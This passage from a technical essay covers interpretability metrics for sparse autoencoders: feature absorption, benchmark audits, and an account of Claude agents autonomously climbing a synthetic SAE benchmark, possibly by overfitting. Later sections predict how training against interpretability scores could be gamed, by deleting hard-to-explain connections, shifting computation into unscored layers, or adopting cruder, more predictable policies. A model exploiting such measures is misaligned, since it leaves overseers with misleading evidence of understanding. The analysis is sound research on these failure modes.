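- A single feature that points along *s* + *t*, active at strength √2. L0 is 1 and the penalty is about 1.41*λ*.

A single feature for "short" reconstructs the activation perfectly, as would separate features for "short" and "starts with S", so training favours the single feature. The "starts with S" feature still activates on "sand" and "seven" but not on "short", because the feature for "short" has absorbed its contribution.

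Chanin and colleagues first showed absorption in a toy model with four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovered all four. When the second concept occurred only alongside the first, the first feature did not activate whenever the second was active. The SAE still recovered the other two concepts perfectly. The first concept was present 25 per cent of the time and the second 5 per cent, so absorption cut the average number of active features for this pair from 0.30 to 0.25.

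They then found the same pattern in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B. One feature seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of a detector's positives that are right, and recall, the share of true cases it finds.) But this feature did not activate on "short", and a feature for that word activated instead. The "short" feature pointed only about a fifth as much towards "starts with S" but activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed about the same amount of the concept.

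Two ablations confirmed that the model used this contribution. Ablating the "short" feature reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than ablating any other feature. After the team removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect.

In feature splitting, unlike absorption, a concept divides into several recognizable parts. In another SAE, "starts with L" split into one feature for capital L and one for lower-case l. This does little harm, because anyone who looks at the two features can see what happened. It is much harder to notice that a feature fails to activate on "short", because the texts that do activate it all fit its description, and a random sample of inactive texts will rarely contain that word.

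Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in SAEs with fewer active features or larger dictionaries. Their rates are probably too low, since they counted only cases where the main feature did not activate at all and one other feature clearly took its place. They studied only spelling, but they worry about the same failure in features that are supposed to track deception. Such a feature could look reliable in every example a researcher reads and still miss particular kinds of deception.

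### Whether the gains carried over

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of seven designs and ran eight kinds of test on them. The oldest design reconstructed activations worst, and all the others scored higher than it on four tests of whether features capture concepts cleanly. So some of the progress on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy came with better features.

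Among the newer designs, the standard trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction poorly predicted performance on the eight tests. With fewer than 100 active features, BatchTopK had the best reconstruction and the Matryoshka SAE came fifth, but the Matryoshka SAE did best on five of the tests, especially with between 40 and 200 active features. In this design, the first part of the dictionary must reconstruct the activation on its own, and so must each larger part that contains it, up to the full dictionary. This favours keeping separate features for general concepts instead of letting more specific features absorb them.

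Larger dictionaries raised the reconstruction and automated explanation scores of every design. They also made absorption worse, although only slightly for the Matryoshka SAE. A team that looked only at the two popular scores would have kept enlarging its dictionaries without noticing that absorption was getting worse.

An audit of these tests has since weakened part of the evidence. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked whether the scores change with the random seed, whether they improve as an SAE trains, and whether they agree with the truth on artificial data where the right features are known. (He is also a co-author of SAEBench.) Two of the five tests on which the Matryoshka SAE led did badly:

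| Test | What a good score should mean | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | General features have few gaps | Not included, as it diagnoses one specific fault |
| Sparse probing | One or a few features identify a labelled concept | Tracks the truth fairly well, but good SAEs all score near the maximum |
| RAVEL | Researchers can edit one fact and leave related facts alone | The overall score is stable, but the part that measures whether the edit worked is noisier |
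| Spurious correlation removal | Ablating a few features removes a classifier's bias | Avoid |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Ablating a concept's features harms only that concept | Avoid |

On the spurious correlation removal test, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than one that Chanin had built by hand from the correct features. Scores for targeted probe perturbation fell during training in every SAE he examined, at least when the test ablated 50 or more features. Karvonen and colleagues mostly reported results for 20 features, so the worst failures do not apply directly to their comparison. I still would not put much weight on either test, and the Matryoshka SAE's lead now rests mainly on the other three.

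The audit also shows why reconstruction error is a tempting target to optimise. Chanin trained four versions of the Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, each from three random starts. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the versions, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. The automated explanation score was not one of the 7. On several other tests, a different version scored best for each random start. Teams usually compare small variations like these, so they can see steady progress on reconstruction while their measures of understanding show mostly noise.

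Artificial data avoids some of this uncertainty because researchers know which concepts went into it. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations with 768 channels from 16,384 known concepts, some of which occur only when a more general one does. The Matryoshka SAE again found the best features despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit, a design that picks features one at a time to fit whatever part of the activation remains, reconstructed the activations well but found poor features. When the concepts overlapped more, it explained more of the variance but its features matched the real concepts less well, because it used accidental overlaps between concepts to reduce the error.

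Korznikov and colleagues got a different ranking on the same benchmark. With 100 active features, their TopK SAE had both the best reconstruction (95 per cent of the variance) and the best match to the true directions (0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1). Their Matryoshka SAE came last on both, with 84 per cent and 0.38. They used their own training settings and a slightly different measure of the match, which may explain the disagreement. A team therefore can't tell from a good reconstruction score alone whether its features are good.

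### An AI system climbs a benchmark

A benchmark with known answers and a 20-minute training run is well suited to automated research. In *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes*, one of the benchmark's creators describes running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in a loop to improve SAEs on it. In each round, Claude came up with an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE and reported the result. The researcher occasionally added or removed ideas.

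The main score was F1, which here measures how well each feature's activity matches that of the closest real concept. It rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, matching the score of classifiers trained on the right answers. The similarity between the SAE's directions and the real ones rose from 0.78 to 0.84. One of the best ideas, from a 2010 paper the researcher had never heard of, was to refine over a few steps the SAE's first guess at which features are active. With more than three steps, the SAE explained more variance but its features no longer tracked the real concepts well.

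The improvements have not clearly carried over to language models. One setting of the refinement method seemed to fail on them, and with gentler settings the researcher could not distinguish any benefit from noise. Testing a single change properly can cost more than $1,000, and the results often conflict, with targeted probe perturbation improving while spurious correlation removal gets worse. The later audit advises against both tests, so this check could only have given weak evidence. The researcher suspects that Claude fitted its methods too closely to one artificial model, and plans to use a varied set of artificial models next.

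In the comments, Bart Bussmann reports that his Claude agents had reached 0.989 on the same benchmark, above the trained classifiers' 0.97, with a different method that switches off features that do not help the reconstruction. This could be a real advance or another case of fitting the benchmark, and he had not tested the method on a language model either. Another commenter warns that automated researchers try so many ideas that many of their gains will be noise. In a similar experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the last "improvement" was a change of random seed. The author agrees, but thinks the approach is still worthwhile if one result in ten is useful.

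### Choosing by a score and training on it

Choosing between finished methods optimises a score fairly weakly. Picking the best of seven designs uses less than three bits of information from the score (log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8). If the methods were designed for another goal, they will exploit a flaw in the score only by accident. An automated search optimises the score more strongly because it can try hundreds of designs and build on those that score well.

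Training on the score applies far more optimisation pressure. Each of many thousands of updates can adjust every weight to raise the score, and if exploiting a flaw is the easiest way to do that, training will push the weights towards exploiting it. Absorption arose this way, because the sparsity penalty rewarded it even though no researcher proposed it or selected for it.

Some recent papers train models on other objectives and use an interpretability score only to evaluate the result. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) trains a single SAE to reconstruct activations with any number of active features up to 128. Its detection score was almost the same with 128 active features as with 32, whereas TopK and BatchTopK SAEs tended to score lower when more features were active. Because the SAE wasn't trained to raise its detection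 score, this is better evidence of interpretability than a similar result from one that was. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) trains a whole language model with an ablation mechanism built into training, then calculates an explanation score for every neuron.

*NeuronScope* (2026) optimises the descriptions of neurons without changing the model. An AI agent sees a neuron's earlier descriptions and their scores, then writes a new one intended to score higher. This can't make the neuron itself look simpler, so the main risk is a description that fits the test text too closely. The scores come from text that wasn't used to write the first draft, but after several rounds that text has influenced the description too. A fair final test requires text that the agent has never received a score on.

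*Self-CTRL* (2026) comes closer to training a model to be interpretable. It measures a language model's explanation of its own behaviour by how well the explanation would help someone else predict what the model will do, and treats this as a possible training objective. Its example of an easily predicted model is one that refuses a prompt if and only if it contains the word "bomb". An explanation stating this rule would be accurate and useful for monitoring, but the rule would be a bad policy. If training can change the behaviour as well as the explanation, a model could raise its score by adopting a cruder policy that is easier to predict.

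### Training against the share of explained connections

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest three uses for the share of connections that pass their robust test: comparing architectures, deciding which weights to prune, and serving as a training objective. They hope it could do for interpretability what perplexity, a standard measure of prediction quality, does for capability. They do not report trying this, so the problems described here are predictions based on how the test works.

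The first difficulty would be the amount of computation. Fully scoring one version of a sparse model would mean writing and testing millions of descriptions, 100 for each of tens of thousands of connections. A team would probably train on a small sample or on a faster program that approximates the score. The model could then exploit the approximation's errors as well as the original test's flaws, so the team would still need to run the full test at the end.

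The simplest way to raise the share is to delete connections that are hard to describe. If 150 of a model's 1,000 nonzero connections pass and training removes 500 of the 850 that fail, the share doubles to 30 per cent. This would be progress if the model could still do everything it did before, since only 350 connections would remain unexplained. But if the deleted connections did useful work, the model is easier to explain only because it does less.

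The safeguard is to hold capability fixed, but matching the average loss does not ensure this. Zeroing the query in the string-closing circuit, for example, hardly changed the loss on general text. A model could lose dozens of such rare abilities before the average loss changed noticeably. A team should therefore require the same performance on a broad set of specific tasks as well as the same loss.

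Training could also favour connections that respond to single tokens, which are already the most common kind among those that pass the test. For example, a connection that helps track whether a string is still open may fail because its role depends on a quotation mark many tokens earlier. Training could replace it with several connections that predict a closing mark after common file endings such as ".txt" and ".csv". Each would have a short, accurate description, and together they would close many strings correctly. The share of explained connections would rise, but a list of special cases would have replaced a general mechanism.

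Varied tests would make this harder. They should include texts where the same token calls for different predictions depending on something much earlier, and predicates that can take that earlier text into account. A team could also publish separate pass rates for single-token predicates and longer ones. If only the single-token rate went up, the model may have become simpler in the wrong way. No one measure is likely to be enough, since circuit size and binarization gave conflicting results in Gao's sparse models. A separate test of faithfulness would also be useful, because the ablation method that gave Drori smaller circuits may have made them less faithful.

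Finally, the model could move computation to parts that the test does not score. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled only MLP weights, so a model trained to improve their rate could keep a few simple connections there and do the more difficult computation in its attention heads. Drori's sparse model also has a dense output layer that could do some of this computation. Something similar may have happened with softmax linear units, where some concepts seem to have become harder to find while more neurons passed the raters' test.

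To prevent this, the sample has to include weights from every part of the model, with a separate rate for each part. It would also help to measure how much the model still relies on the parts that score well. Suppose ablating all the MLP layers raised the loss by 2.0 before training on the score, but by only 0.2 afterwards. Other parts of the model would now be doing most of what the MLP layers did before, so a higher pass rate for MLP connections would be little evidence that anyone understands the model better.
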